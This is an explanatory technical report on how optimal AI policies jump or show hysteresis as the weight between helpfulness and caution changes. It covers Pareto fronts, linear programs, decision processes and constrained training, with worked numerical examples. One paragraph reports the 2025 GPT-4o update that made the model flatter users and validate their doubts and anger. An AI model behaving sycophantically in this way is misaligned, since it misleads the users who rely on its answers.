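# Jumps and hysteresis in optimal policies as the weights on objectives change

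## What jumps and hysteresis mean when two objectives share one weight

When a system has two conflicting objectives, its designers often combine them into a single number, with a weight that sets how much each objective counts. The system then looks for the behaviour that maximises this number. A small change in the weight may change the behaviour slightly or not at all. But at some weights, a small change makes the best behaviour switch from one extreme to another, which is called a jump. A system that finds its behaviour by small improvements may also keep the new behaviour after the weight returns to its old value. This is hysteresis, the dependence of a system's state on its history. Physicists have long studied both effects, in boiling liquids and in magnetised iron, and much of the same mathematics applies to training AI systems.

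The weights usually come from trial and error. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want power, water for irrigation and no floods. An engineer assigns a weight to each goal, runs the learning program and changes the weights if the result is bad. Hayes and colleagues call this a semi-blind process. Outcomes need not change in proportion to the weights, so doubling the reward for power may not double the power output.

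### Three policies and one weight

A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. Suppose an AI assistant can follow one of three policies, and its developers score each from 0 to 10 on two objectives, helpfulness and caution. Policy X answers every request and scores (10, 0). Policy Y refuses any request that carries the slightest risk and scores (0, 10). Policy M is a compromise that scores equally on both.

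The weight w is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much helpfulness counts against caution. The weighted sum is

w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × caution.

X therefore gets 10w and Y gets 10(1 − w). M gets the same total at every weight, since its two scores are equal. How good M has to be before any weight selects it can be read off from three versions of it:

| w | X | Y | M = (4, 4) | M = (5, 5) | M = (7, 7) |
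|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

With M = (4, 4), Y is best below w = 0.5 and X is best above it. M is never best, and even at w = 0.5, where it comes closest, it trails the other two by a point. Yet M is a sensible policy, and anyone who required at least 3 points on each objective would have to choose it. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on software that helps people weigh several objectives, uses the standard term "unsupported" for options that no other option beats on both objectives but that no weighted sum selects. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that if the best compromise is such a policy, tuning the weights will never find it, and the designer has to settle for something worse.

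If M is raised to (5, 5), it ties with X and Y only at w = 0.5. A developer would have to set the weight to exactly that value, and even then the weighted sum would not favor M over X or Y.

When M = (7, 7), it is best from w = 0.3 to w = 0.7, and the one large jump becomes two smaller ones. Helpfulness goes from 0 to 7 at w = 0.3 and from 7 to 10 at w = 0.7. Between those values, changing the weight has no effect, even if a developer doubles it from 0.32 to 0.64.

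*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) mentions a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, asks for weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and gets a model that doesn't behave as the user intended. The example with X and M shows how this can happen. At w = 0.75, X scores 7.5 and M scores 7, so the best policy has no caution, even though caution carries a quarter of the weight.

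The weighted sum does not jump. With M = (4, 4), the best weighted sum is 5.1 at both w = 0.49 and w = 0.51, while helpfulness goes from 0 to 10. A developer who watches only the weighted sum will miss the change.

### The trade-off curve

Each policy is a point on a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and caution on the vertical axis. The trade-off curve, also called the Pareto front, consists of the points that no policy can beat on one objective without doing worse on the other. It runs from Y at the top left down to X at the bottom right.

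Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w). The line is nearly flat when caution has most of the weight and steep when helpfulness does. The best policy is the last achievable point the line touches as it slides away from the origin. Changing w tilts the line and may change which point it touches last.

How far that point moves depends on the shape of the curve. Seoane and Solé (2015) worked this out for designs in general in *Multiobjective Optimization and Phase Transitions*, though they minimise costs, so their graphs are the other way round from this one. If the curve bulges outward without corners, the point of contact moves along it smoothly. For example, if the curve is a quarter circle of radius 10 from Y to X, the best policy at w = 0.50 scores about 7.07 on each objective, and the best policy at w = 0.51 scores about 7.21 on helpfulness. Halving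 the step in w roughly halves the step in helpfulness.

If the curve has a dent, the line touches the points on both edges of the dent at one particular weight, and past that weight it touches only the far one. No weight selects the points inside the dent, such as M = (4, 4). If the curve is straight, as with M = (5, 5), all points tie at a single weight, and one end wins below that weight and the other above it.

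Seoane and Solé give real optimisation problems with these shapes. One is a simple model of language in which speakers and listeners each want to save effort. Its trade-off curve is straight. The best language has a single word for everything on one side of the critical weight and a separate word for each object on the other. Languages in between are optimal only at the critical weight.

The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) therefore warns that weighted sums tend to pick extreme solutions, and calls their use problematic when nobody knows the shape of the curve beforehand. In AI training, the shape is usually unknown. Jumps can also happen when the curve bulges outward. In the example, M = (7, 7) lies well beyond the straight line from Y to X, but the best policy still jumps twice because there are no policies between the three points.

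### Jumps and steep changes

A jump is a change in the policy that does not shrink to zero as the change in the weight does. A change can be fast without being a jump. Suppose helpfulness climbs evenly from 0 to 10 as w goes from 0.49 to 0.51. Someone who tries only w = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 will see scores of 0, 5 and 10 and may suspect a jump. But within the steep range, a step of 0.002 changes helpfulness by one point, and a step of 0.0002 changes it by a tenth of a point. If X and Y are the only candidates, helpfulness instead changes by 10 points at w = 0.5, however small the step across it.

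In a milder kind of break, the policy stays constant over a range of weights and then begins to change gradually. The policy is continuous at that point, but its rate of change jumps. Seoane and Solé found both kinds of break in the problem of designing networks with low link costs and short paths. The optimal design jumped at a weight of about 0.34, while only its rate of change jumped at about 0.59.

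### Hysteresis and lag

A household thermostat is the standard example of hysteresis. In IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2007), Dennis Bernstein describes one set at 70 °F that turns the furnace on when the house cools to 68 °F and off when it warms to 72 °F. At 70 °F the furnace may be on or off, depending on whether the house was last at 68 °F or 72 °F.

Lag can produce a similar loop. A thermometer that trails the room by one minute reads a degree too low while the room warms by one degree a minute, and a degree too high while it cools at the same rate, so a plot of reading against temperature forms a loop two degrees wide. If the room changes ten times more slowly, this loop shrinks to a fifth of a degree, but the thermostat's loop stays four degrees wide. Bernstein uses this difference to separate hysteresis, where the loop persists as the input slows down, from ordinary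 delay, where it collapses.

A policy shows hysteresis when its behaviour at a given weight depends on the weights visited before, however slowly the weight moves. Lag also makes upward and downward sweeps of the weight differ, but that difference disappears when the sweeps are slow enough.

Hysteresis occurs because the system has more than one stable state for the same input. Morris bases the definition in *What is Hysteresis?* on this, and adds that the system must settle much faster than the input changes. But Morris also notes that in real materials, thermal fluctuations can change the magnetisation while the applied field stays constant, and that some magnetic materials approach a single curve, with no loop, when the field changes very slowly. Noise can evidently move a system out of a state it would otherwise stay in, and neural network training is also noisy.

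### Global and local optimisers

Whether hysteresis can occur depends on how the system searches for a policy. A global optimiser always finds the best policy for the current weight. That policy can jump as the weight changes, but when the weight returns to an earlier value, the optimiser finds the same policy as before, unless several policies tie exactly for best at that weight.

A local optimiser improves its current policy by small steps and can stop at one that is only better than its near neighbours. Neural networks learn in roughly this way, by many small adjustments to their parameters. As the weight changes, the optimiser's policy can jump, and it may not return when the weight is changed back. *Realization of Arbitrary Hysteresis by a Low-dimensional Gradient Flow* (2015) gives the standard illustration, a landscape with two valleys and a control that tilts it. A ball in the left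 valley stays there after the right valley has become deeper, and leaves only when the tilt has made the left valley disappear (at a fold point).

The three policies can produce the same hysteresis. Let M = (4, 4), and suppose the assistant can get from Y to X only through M, moving whenever the next policy has a higher weighted sum. As w rises, X overtakes Y at 0.5, but the assistant stays at Y because M is still worse than Y. Y falls below M's 4 points only when w exceeds 0.6, and the assistant then moves to M and straight on to X. As w falls again, the assistant stays at X until w is below 0.4. At w = 0.5 it may be following either X or Y, like the furnace at 70 °F. With M = (7, 7) there is no hysteresis, because the assistant switches policies at 0.3 and 0.7 whether w is rising or falling.

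Language models are closer to the local case. Kim and colleagues write that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, generally cannot reach the exact optimum, and they measure their method against what the training procedure can achieve. That alone does not produce hysteresis. If a developer starts every run from the same base model and changes only the weight, the resulting policy does not depend on earlier weights. Hysteresis becomes a risk when training continues from a policy trained under an earlier weight.

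### Where such weights occur in AI training

The most direct case is a model trained on a mixture of rewards. OpenAI trains its chat models this way, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the relative weighting of the reward signals shapes the final behaviour. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This suggests that the balance of rewards matters, but it isn't evidence of a jump, because several things changed at once and OpenAI didn't give the weights.

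A penalty is equivalent to a weight, because maximising skill minus k times the violations picks the same policy as maximising a weighted sum with w = 1/(1 + k) on skill and the rest on avoiding violations. *TherapyGym* (2026), a project to train and test therapy chatbots, tried penalty strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, which correspond to w = 1, 0.91, 0.83 and 0.5. The two strongest penalties often destabilised training, so the developers settled on 0.1. Lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0 raised the rate of safety violations from 0.13 to 0.43. This threefold rise between neighbouring settings could be a jump, a steep slope or quite a gentle one.

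Proportions of training data also work as weights. If a share r of the text comes from one source and the rest from another, the average training loss is r times the loss on the first plus 1 − r times the loss on the second. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed a share r of invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many facts the models could recall. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing at r = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and 80% at r = 0.4. They explain this by the model's limited capacity, which below a threshold value of r reduces the average loss more when used for web text. For a smaller model they tried steps of 0.05, and recall stayed near zero up to r = 0.25 and climbed steadily once r was above 0.3. Both models show a threshold, but the finer steps suggest that recall rises gradually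 beyond it rather than jumping.

Anyone predicting such a change should first use the scores of the available policies to calculate the weight at which the best policy switches, then judge how sharp the switch will be. They should next model the learner, including where training starts and whether small steps can take it from the old policy to the new one. Before making predictions about a system in use, they should test the model by sweeping the weight in both directions, slowly enough for lag to disappear.

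## Calculating the weights at which the best policy switches

With three policies, a table of weighted sums is enough to find the switching weights. Most systems have too many policies to list in a table, often infinitely many. But if the limits on what a system can do are linear, the best policy at any weight is one of a finite number of corner points, and the switching weights can be calculated with arithmetic.

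### Linear programs and corner solutions

Suppose a developer has 10 days of staff time and 16 units of computing power to spend on improving an assistant. Each point of helpfulness takes one day and two units, and each point of caution takes one day and one unit. If a is the helpfulness score and b the caution score, the developer can reach every pair with

a + b ≤ 10, 2a + b ≤ 16, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0,

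and wants the pair with the highest weighted sum, wa + (1 − w)b. This is a linear program, a problem in which the objective and all the limits are sums of variables multiplied by constants. On a graph, the achievable pairs fill a four-sided region with corners, or vertices, at (0, 0), (0, 10), (6, 4) and (8, 0).

One of the vertices is always at least as good as every other point. For example, if the developer starts at (3, 5) with w = 0.6, the weighted sum is 3.8. More helpfulness raises the sum, so the developer can move right until staff time runs out at (5, 5), where the sum is 5. After that, each extra point of helpfulness requires giving up a point of caution, but at this weight the sum still rises by 0.2. The developer can therefore continue until computing power also runs out at (6, 4), where the sum is 5.2.

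The same walk works from any point and with any number of variables. At a point that isn't a vertex, there is room to move both ways along some straight line. The weighted sum changes at a constant rate along that line, so at least one direction doesn't lower it. Moving that way leads to another limit, and repeating the step eventually leads to a vertex.

The argument requires the weighted sum to be bounded. In one example from the lecture slides *Sensitivity Analysis for LPs*, a best solution exists only when the parameter is between 5/4 and 11/3. Each of three vertices is best over part of that range, and outside it the objective can be improved without limit.

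In the developer's problem, (0, 0) is never best. The other three vertices have these weighted sums:

| w | (0, 10) | (6, 4) | (8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.00 | 4.80 | 3.20 |
| 0.49 | 5.10 | 4.98 | 3.92 |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.51 | 4.90 | 5.02 | 4.08 |
| 0.60 | 4.00 | 5.20 | 4.80 |
| 2/3 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| 0.70 | 3.00 | 5.40 | 5.60 |

The best policy switches at w = 1/2 and w = 2/3. Between w = 0.49 and w = 0.51, helpfulness rises from 0 to 6 and caution drops from 10 to 4, while the best weighted sum falls only from 5.10 to 5.02. From w = 1/2 to w = 2/3, the best policy stays at the vertex (6, 4). A best policy that stays at one vertex while the weight changes is called a corner solution.

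There is a simple formula for the weight at which two neighbouring vertices tie:

switching weight = caution lost ÷ (caution lost + helpfulness gained).

Going from (0, 10) to (6, 4) loses 6 points of caution and gains 6 of helpfulness, so the best policy switches when the weight on helpfulness reaches 6/(6 + 6) = 1/2. Going on to (8, 0) loses 4 and gains 2, so the next switch comes at 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3. Further along the trade-off curve, each added point of helpfulness means giving up more caution, so the next switch requires a higher weight.

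### The best weighted sum as a function of the weight

The weighted sum of a single policy is b + (a − b)w, which is a straight line when plotted against w. The best weighted sum at each weight is the height of the highest line there, so its graph is the upper envelope of the lines. Where one line overtakes another, the two have the same height, so the best weighted sum is continuous even where the policy jumps.

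The envelope is also convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. At a weight halfway between two others, the best policy's weighted sum is the average of that same policy's sums at the two outer weights, and the best sums at those weights are at least as high.

In the example, the envelope slopes down at a rate of 10 until w = 0.5, then up at a rate of 2, and after w = 2/3 up at a rate of 8. A jump in the policy therefore appears as a kink. A developer who has logged only the best weighted sum can recover the scores from the slope, because

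a = best weighted sum + (1 − w) × slope.

At w = 0.49 this gives 5.10 − 0.51 × 10 = 0, and at w = 0.51 it gives 5.02 + 0.49 × 2 = 6.

*Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* (Luo, Li and Pappas, 2025) proves the same pattern for a sensor that decides at every moment whether to transmit a reading. The sensor balances a penalty for sending messages against a penalty for errors at the receiver. As the penalty per message rises, the best transmission rate stays constant, drops, and stays constant again, while the combined penalty is continuous and piecewise linear. The combined penalty curve is concave because the paper, like most of this literature, minimises penalties.

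### Why a global optimiser shows no hysteresis

As w rises, the helpfulness of the best policy never falls. Suppose policy P is best at some weight, and policy Q is less helpful than P. Each policy's weighted sum is a straight line in w, so P's lead over Q is too. The lead is at least zero at that weight, because P is best there, and positive at w = 1, where only helpfulness counts. It is therefore positive at every higher weight, so Q can't be best at any of them.

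The same argument with the objectives swapped shows that caution never rises as w increases. Neither argument depends on the shape of the region, so both hold even for a short list of policies or a trade-off curve with a dent.

The order in which the optimiser visits the weights doesn't matter, except at a tie. Suppose w rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.55. The best policies at 0.51 and 0.6 both had a helpfulness of 6. Since the best policy's helpfulness never falls as w rises, it must also be 6 at 0.55. At the tie at w = 0.5, an optimiser that keeps its current policy will have (0, 10) on the way up and (6, 4) on the way down, but any move away from 0.5 removes the difference.

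Developers can use this as a check. If helpfulness falls when its weight rises, or if two sweeps disagree over a whole range of weights, then either the system is not finding the best policy, something other than the weight has changed, or the measurements are noisy.

### Decisions in sequence

Assistants usually make a series of choices, and earlier choices affect which situations come later. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A policy assigns a probability to every action in every state. In general, the scores are not linear in these probabilities, because the chance of reaching a late state depends on products of the probabilities of earlier choices.

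Each score is linear in the visit frequencies, which measure how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state. The score is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action. The frequencies must also satisfy two kinds of linear constraint: none can be negative, and the policy must act in each state exactly as often as the system starts or arrives there.

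Any set of frequencies within these limits belongs to some policy. Dividing the frequency of each action in a state by the total for that state gives the probability that the policy takes that action there. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) sets out this calculation for processes with a fixed number of steps, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same for endless processes in which later visits count for less. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program.

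For example, suppose a user makes two requests, and the assistant can answer each one freely or carefully. For the first request, a free answer earns 6 points of helpfulness and a careful one 6 points of caution. For the second, a free answer earns 2 points of helpfulness and a careful one 4 points of caution. If f₁ and f₂ are the frequencies of free answers and c₁ and c₂ those of careful ones, the program is

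a = 6f₁ + 2f₂, b = 6c₁ + 4c₂, f₁ + c₁ = 1, f₂ + c₂ = 1,

with no frequency below zero. Two careful answers score (0, 10). A free answer followed by a careful one scores (6, 4), and two free answers score (8, 0). These are the three vertices from before, with the same switching weights. At w = 1/2 the assistant changes its first answer, and at w = 2/3 its second. The remaining combination, careful and then free, scores (2, 6) and is never best.

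Now suppose that half of all users leave after a careful first answer. The last equation becomes f₂ + c₂ = f₁ + c₁/2. Two careful answers now score (0, 8) on average, and the first switching weight drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The rewards haven't changed, so a developer who calculated this weight from the rewards alone would get it wrong.

A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the frequencies of deterministic policies are exactly the vertices of the linear program. A deterministic policy can't be a mixture of two policies with different frequencies, because at least one of the two would sometimes take another action, and so would the mixture. Conversely, every vertex is the only optimum for some reward. Every reward has an optimal deterministic policy, so the vertex must be that policy's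 frequencies.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has the same result for long-run averages, assuming that the system settles into a single group of states under any policy. Some deterministic policies share a vertex. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) points out that two deterministic policies have identical frequencies if they differ only in states that neither reaches.

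Because policies can also choose at random, the trade-off curve of a decision process never curves inward. For example, no weight selects the compromise M = (4, 4) over both X = (10, 0) and Y = (0, 10). If the assistant tosses a coin before each conversation to choose between X and Y, it scores (5, 5) on average, which beats M on both objectives. But the assistant then shows no caution in about half of conversations, so a developer may have good reason to prefer M.

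Dents may matter more for language models. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed weights can't find the best trade-offs in such training, because a model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear way. But non-linearity alone doesn't create a dent in the curve. A language model picks its words at random, so a large enough one could imitate a coin toss between two other models, which would fill the dent. It would still be difficult to find the best policy by small steps. Lu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and adjusted the weights on accuracy, brevity and clarity during training. They report better trade-offs than with fixed weights, in fewer steps. Either dents or faster learning could explain this result.

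### Finding every switching weight

Trying out weights at regular intervals can miss a policy that is best only between two of them. The Eisner–Severance method misses none, as long as the developer has a solver that finds the best policy for any given weight. Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems*, trace it to work on shared databases and note that researchers on multi-objective problems invented it independently. For the developer's problem it goes as follows:

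1. Solve at both ends. At w = 0 the best policy is (0, 10), and at w = 1 it is (8, 0).
2. Calculate where these two tie. 10(1 − w) equals 8w at w = 5/9.
3. Solve at that weight. The best policy there is (6, 4), with a weighted sum of 5.11 against 4.44 for the other two, so it joins the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each pair of neighbours. (0, 10) and (6, 4) tie at 1/2, and (6, 4) and (8, 0) tie at 2/3. The solver finds nothing better at either weight, so both are switching weights and the search is over.

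This took five runs of the solver. In general, if B policies are each best at some weight, the method needs between 2B − 1 and 3B − 2 runs. The extra runs can be needed when the solver, at a weight where policies tie, returns a point from the middle of an edge. Ties at the two end weights also need to be handled. If several policies tie for the top caution score at w = 0, the search should start from the most helpful of them. *A General Multicriteria Optimization Perspective on Resilience* (2026) includes this rule in its version of the search.

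One could instead repeatedly halve an interval of weights and check whether the helpfulness score differs between its ends. Luo and colleagues explain that this is slow because the score is constant almost everywhere, so each switch takes many runs to pin down. Even then, the result is only a narrow interval, whereas intersecting the lines gives the exact weight.

If the solver is only approximately right, the switching weights become imprecise. For example, a solver that returns any policy whose weighted sum is within 2% of the best may return either (0, 10) or (6, 4) at any weight from about 0.492 to 0.508. According to Nemesch and colleagues, a variant of the method still works with such a solver. For every weight, the list it produces includes a policy whose sum is almost as close to the best as the solver would get at that weight. But the list may leave out policies that are best only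 by a small margin, along with their switching weights.

### How many switches there can be

The number of deterministic policies grows very fast with the number of states. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are more than a million. Usually only a few of them are best at some weight, but there are exceptions. Katta Murty showed in 1980 that a linear program with n variables can have 2^(n/2) different best solutions as one parameter varies, which is more than a million for 40 variables. In Murty's program the parameter changes the limits in the constraints, but Nemesch and colleagues write that a standard duality argument extends the result to programs in which the parameter changes only the objective.

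The number of switches can also grow exponentially in problems made up of yes-or-no choices. Carstensen's *Complexity of Some Parametric Integer and Network Programming Problems* (1983) describes a workshop that divides jobs between two machines, with running costs that depend on how busy the workshop is. If the costs double from each job to the next, every possible division of the jobs is cheapest at some level of activity, so ten jobs, which can be divided in 1,024 ways, give 1,023 switches.

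The article left open whether finding the shortest route through a network could produce so many switches. This matters here because finding a route is a simple decision process, with junctions as states and roads as actions. In a doctoral thesis of the same year, Carstensen proved that in a network with n junctions, the number of switches can grow as n to a power proportional to log n. That is slower than exponential growth but eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan (2019), in *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs*, proved that this can happen even in networks that can be drawn on a flat map without any roads crossing, which refuted a conjecture that such networks would be easier.

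These constructions rely on very large or finely graded numbers. Helpfulness rises at every switch, so if it can only be a whole number from 0 to 10, there are at most ten switches, however many policies there are. Carstensen gives a similar bound for yes-or-no problems with small whole-number costs. When there are many switches, each also tends to be small. In the workshop with ten jobs, the part of the cost that depends on activity changes by only 1/1,023 of its range at each switch, so a graph of it would look like a slope.

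### Constraints instead of weights

The point (3, 7) lies on the straight edge between (0, 10) and (6, 4), and a developer might well prefer it to both ends. But like M = (5, 5) between X and Y, it can only tie with the ends, which it does at w = 1/2. *A General Multicriteria Optimization Perspective on Resilience* notes that in a linear program with two objectives, every point on the trade-off curve is optimal at some weight. A point inside an edge, however, is never the only optimum.

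The developer can select (3, 7) by maximising a under the constraint that b is at least 7, since a + b can't exceed 10. No deterministic policy achieves this score in the conversation with two requests, but the assistant can get it by answering the first request freely half the time and always answering the second carefully.

Luo and colleagues prove that in decision processes with two objectives, mixing two neighbouring deterministic policies can always produce an optimal policy under such a constraint. Each time the system reaches a certain state, a biased coin toss decides which of the two policies it follows until it returns there. The bias must account for how long each policy takes to return. If one takes three times as long as the other, with a fair coin the system would follow it three quarters of the time.

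The main advantage of a constraint is that the scores change gradually when the developer adjusts it. Lowering the limit from 7 to 6.9 raises helpfulness from 3 to 3.1, while no weight can reliably produce a helpfulness score between 0 and 6. Each conversation still follows one of the two behaviors, and adjusting the limit changes only how often each occurs.

Constraints are also less sensitive than fixed weights to changes in the scale of a reward. Suppose a new grader gives 20% more points for the same helpful answers. The first switching weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.45, so caution would drop from 10 to 4 for a developer who had chosen w = 0.48, but would stay at 7 for one who used the constraint.

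On the other hand, the developer has to choose the limit. No policy satisfies b ≥ 11. With b ≥ 1, the best policy scores (7.5, 1), although gaining three more points of caution would lower helpfulness by only 1.5 points. That trade would be worthwhile at a weight of 0.6, but the constraint doesn't take it into account. Luo and colleagues make the same objection to fixed budgets for their sensor, which would use up its allowance of messages even when the last ones hardly improved the estimates. They recommend calculating the whole trade-off curve first. In their simulations, this took about as much computation as solving a single constrained problem, so a developer could check the rate of exchange between the objectives along the curve before choosing a limit.

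Another drawback is that the constraint holds only on average. In the example, half of the conversations have a caution score of 4. If every conversation must reach 7, the assistant has to answer both requests carefully, which loses all 3 points of helpfulness. A policy that meets this requirement is also harder to learn. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the learner gets its reward only at the end, when the final scores are known. If outcomes are partly random, it must also keep track of its scores so far, because the best next action depends on them.

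Constraints can also make training unstable. One common way to enforce them is to have the system maximise a + μ(b − 7), where the multiplier μ rises while caution, b, is below the limit of 7 and falls while it is above. Like a penalty, μ corresponds to a weight, here w = 1/(1 + μ), so the best policy jumps at μ = 1.

Suppose μ starts at 0.9, rises by 0.05 for every missing point of caution and falls by 0.05 for every extra point. The best policy is (6, 4), which is 3 points short, so μ rises to 1.05. The best policy is then (0, 10), which is 3 points over, so μ falls back to 0.9, and the cycle repeats forever. The policies average (3, 7), but a developer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets a caution score of 4 or 10. Caution still swings by 6 points if the adjustments are smaller. For example, if μ starts at 0.99 and changes by 0.005 per point, it alternates between 0.99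 and 1.005, and the best policy still switches each time. A learner that responds slowly can make matters worse, because μ overshoots further before the behaviour changes.

The developer can get around this by keeping both policies and choosing between them at random in the right proportion. They can also add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy and makes the best policy change gradually as μ changes.

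## Judging whether the change will be abrupt or gradual

A developer with a complete list of policies and their scores can calculate every switching weight. Usually, though, the developer has scores for only a few trained models, and there may be many untested policies between them. Language models also choose their words at random, and most training penalises them for moving far from an earlier model. Untested policies and randomness can each make an apparent jump a gradual change. To judge how abrupt a change will be, the developer has to look at the shape of the trade-off curve and at how random the policy is.

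### The shape of the trade-off curve

*A multiobjective optimization approach to statistical mechanics* (Seoane and Solé, 2013) matches the shapes of trade-off curves to phase transitions in physics. A jump corresponds to a first-order transition, as when water boils. A milder break, in which only the rate of change jumps, corresponds to a second-order transition, as when iron cools and begins to magnetise. Seoane and Solé minimise their objectives, so the curves they call convex bulge outward in this report, and those they call concave bow inward.

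| Curve when scores are maximised | Their term | Best policy as w rises | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulges outward, with slopes from flat to vertical | convex | changes smoothly | none |
| Bulges outward, with a corner or a missing range of slopes at one end | convex, with a sharp edge or abrupt end | stays put over a range of weights, changes smoothly elsewhere | second-order |
| Straight | straight | jumps from end to end, with all points tied at one weight | similar to first-order |
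| Bows inward or has a dent | concave, or with a cavity | jumps across the dent | first-order |

It is easy to overlook an abrupt end to the trade-off curve. Suppose caution falls by half a point per point of helpfulness at first, and this rate rises steadily to one and a half, so that the curve is b = 10 − a/2 − a²/20. Adding helpfulness improves the weighted total as long as w/(1 − w) exceeds the current rate, 1/2 + a/10. Helpfulness therefore stays at 0 until w = 1/3, then climbs to 1.7 at w = 0.4, 5 at w = 0.5 and 10 at w = 0.6, where it stops again. It never jumps, but a developer who raises w from 0.1 to 0.3 and sees no effect could wrongly conclude that the weight doesn't matter.

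Letting the policy choose at random doesn't remove a jump. Randomizing replaces a dent in the trade-off curve with a straight edge, and the best policy still jumps from one end of that edge to the other at the same weight.

Seoane and Solé (2015) conclude in *Phase transitions in Pareto optimal complex networks* that the choice of objectives determines whether there is a transition, and of which type, and that the need for a drastic redesign does not. A large difference between the two extremes is therefore a poor guide to whether the change will be abrupt. They studied how to design networks that are cheap to build and have short paths. If every link costs the same and path length is the number of links, the best network jumps between a star, in which every point connects only to a central hub, and a network with all possible links. The curve of best trade-offs between these two is straight,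 because each link added to a star shortens exactly one path, from two steps to one, so the rate of exchange between cost and path length never changes. When longer links cost more, the curve has a different shape and the transitions change with it. A developer who redefines a reward may therefore create or remove a jump, even if the model's abilities stay the same.

If there is a jump, it should appear at the same weight in every measure that distinguishes the policies. This holds only if policies with equal scores are also alike on that measure. Language models may not meet this condition, because two models can have the same scores for helpfulness and caution but differ in tone. The tone could then change while the scores stay the same.

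A dent also matters for systems that search by small steps. In their 2013 paper, Seoane and Solé plot the combined cost of every design on a dented curve as a landscape, where lower is better. By the time the weight is 0.3, a second valley has formed. It becomes deeper than the first at a weight between 0.43 and 0.5, but a system in the first valley that searches by small steps may stay there until the weight is near 0.8.

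### Telling a jump from a steep slope

The curves a^p + b^p = 1 show how closely a smooth change can resemble a jump. Both scores now run from 0 to 1. The curve is a quarter circle if p = 2, a straight line if p = 1, and bows inward if p is below 1. When p is above 1, a small gain in a costs (a/b)^(p−1) times as much b. The best policy is at the point where this rate equals w/(1 − w), which gives

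a/b = (w/(1 − w))^(1/(p−1)).

The best policy's helpfulness, a, is then as follows:

| w | p = 2 | p = 1.1 | p = 1.01 | p = 1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |

With p = 1.1, the ratio a/b goes from 0.13 at w = 0.45 to 7.4 at w = 0.55, but the policy never jumps. With p = 1.01, a developer who tried weights in steps of 0.01 would see almost the whole change in two steps. With steps of 0.001, they would see a gradual change, with helpfulness rising by about 0.1 per step. When p is close to 1, the ratio goes from 1/9 to 9 over a range of weights about 1.1 × (p − 1) wide, which is 0.11 for p = 1.1 and 0.011 for p = 1.01.

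The formula fails for p below 1 because it gives the worst point on the curve instead of the best. With p = 0.5 and w = 0.5, for example, it gives the compromise (0.25, 0.25), which has a weighted sum of 0.25, while either end of the curve has a weighted sum of 0.5.

A developer who has trained models at several fixed weights and finds a gap in their scores can't tell from the gap alone whether it contains a dent, a straight edge or a slight outward bulge. One way to find out is to train another model under a constraint, such as a minimum caution score, that forces its scores into the gap. If the new model's scores lie outside the straight line between its neighbours, some weight favours it over both. If they lie inside the line and training found the best model possible, there is a dent.

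This works only if the scores are precise. The policy with equal scores gets 0.5 on each objective on a straight line and 0.503 on the curve with p = 1.01, a difference too small to detect in a noisy test. The difference may not matter to someone who can only set the weight to the nearest 0.01, since the line and the curve would give nearly the same results.

### Why a unique best policy can't jump

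The maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959, applies to both the smooth curves and the dented ones. For policies described by a finite list of numbers, it requires that the total score changes continuously with the policy and the weight, and that the set of possible policies is bounded, includes its own boundary and stays the same as the weight changes. The best total score then changes continuously with the weight. As the weight approaches some value, the best policies can only approach policies that are best at that value. If only one policy is best at that value, the best policies must approach it, so the policy doesn't jump there.

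To see why, suppose the best policies approached some other policy, Q, as w approached 0.6. Each of them is at least as good as every rival at its own weight. Because the total score is continuous, Q would also be at least as good as every rival at 0.6. Q would then tie for best, which contradicts the assumption that only one policy is best at 0.6.

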